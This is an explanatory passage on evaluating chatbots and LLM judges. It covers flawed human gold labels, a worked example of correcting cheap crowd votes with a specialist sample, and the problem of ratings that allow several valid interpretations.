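Researchers who study corrections usually assume that human ratings are correct. Deriu and colleagues treat them as the truth, and Kim treats them as a gold standard, while noting that this is often a practical choice in medicine. The assumption can be badly wrong. When Chaganty and colleagues had people check the reference answers in a well-known collection of questions, only 73.5% were correct. A word-overlap metric would have given a chatbot a higher score for repeating the incorrect ones.

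The same formula can correct the votes if better but more expensive judgements are available. Dorner and colleagues note that their results hold for any cheap source of labels, including crowd workers. Suppose A wins 54% of a large number of votes. Specialists with reference solutions then judge a random sample of the prompts for accuracy and choose A less often than the voters did, by 8 percentage points. A's corrected win rate for accuracy is 46%, which puts B ahead. The specialists' sample needs its own margin of error. The limits on savings also apply, since votes that predict the specialists' verdicts poorly do little to reduce the number of specialist labels needed.

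A better judgement cannot settle every disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations of the same item. Researchers who merge the ratings into one "gold" label count a judge as wrong for choosing another reasonable answer, and a correction based on that label will push the metric towards one interpretation. They can instead define the criterion more narrowly or record every rating that people consider reasonable.
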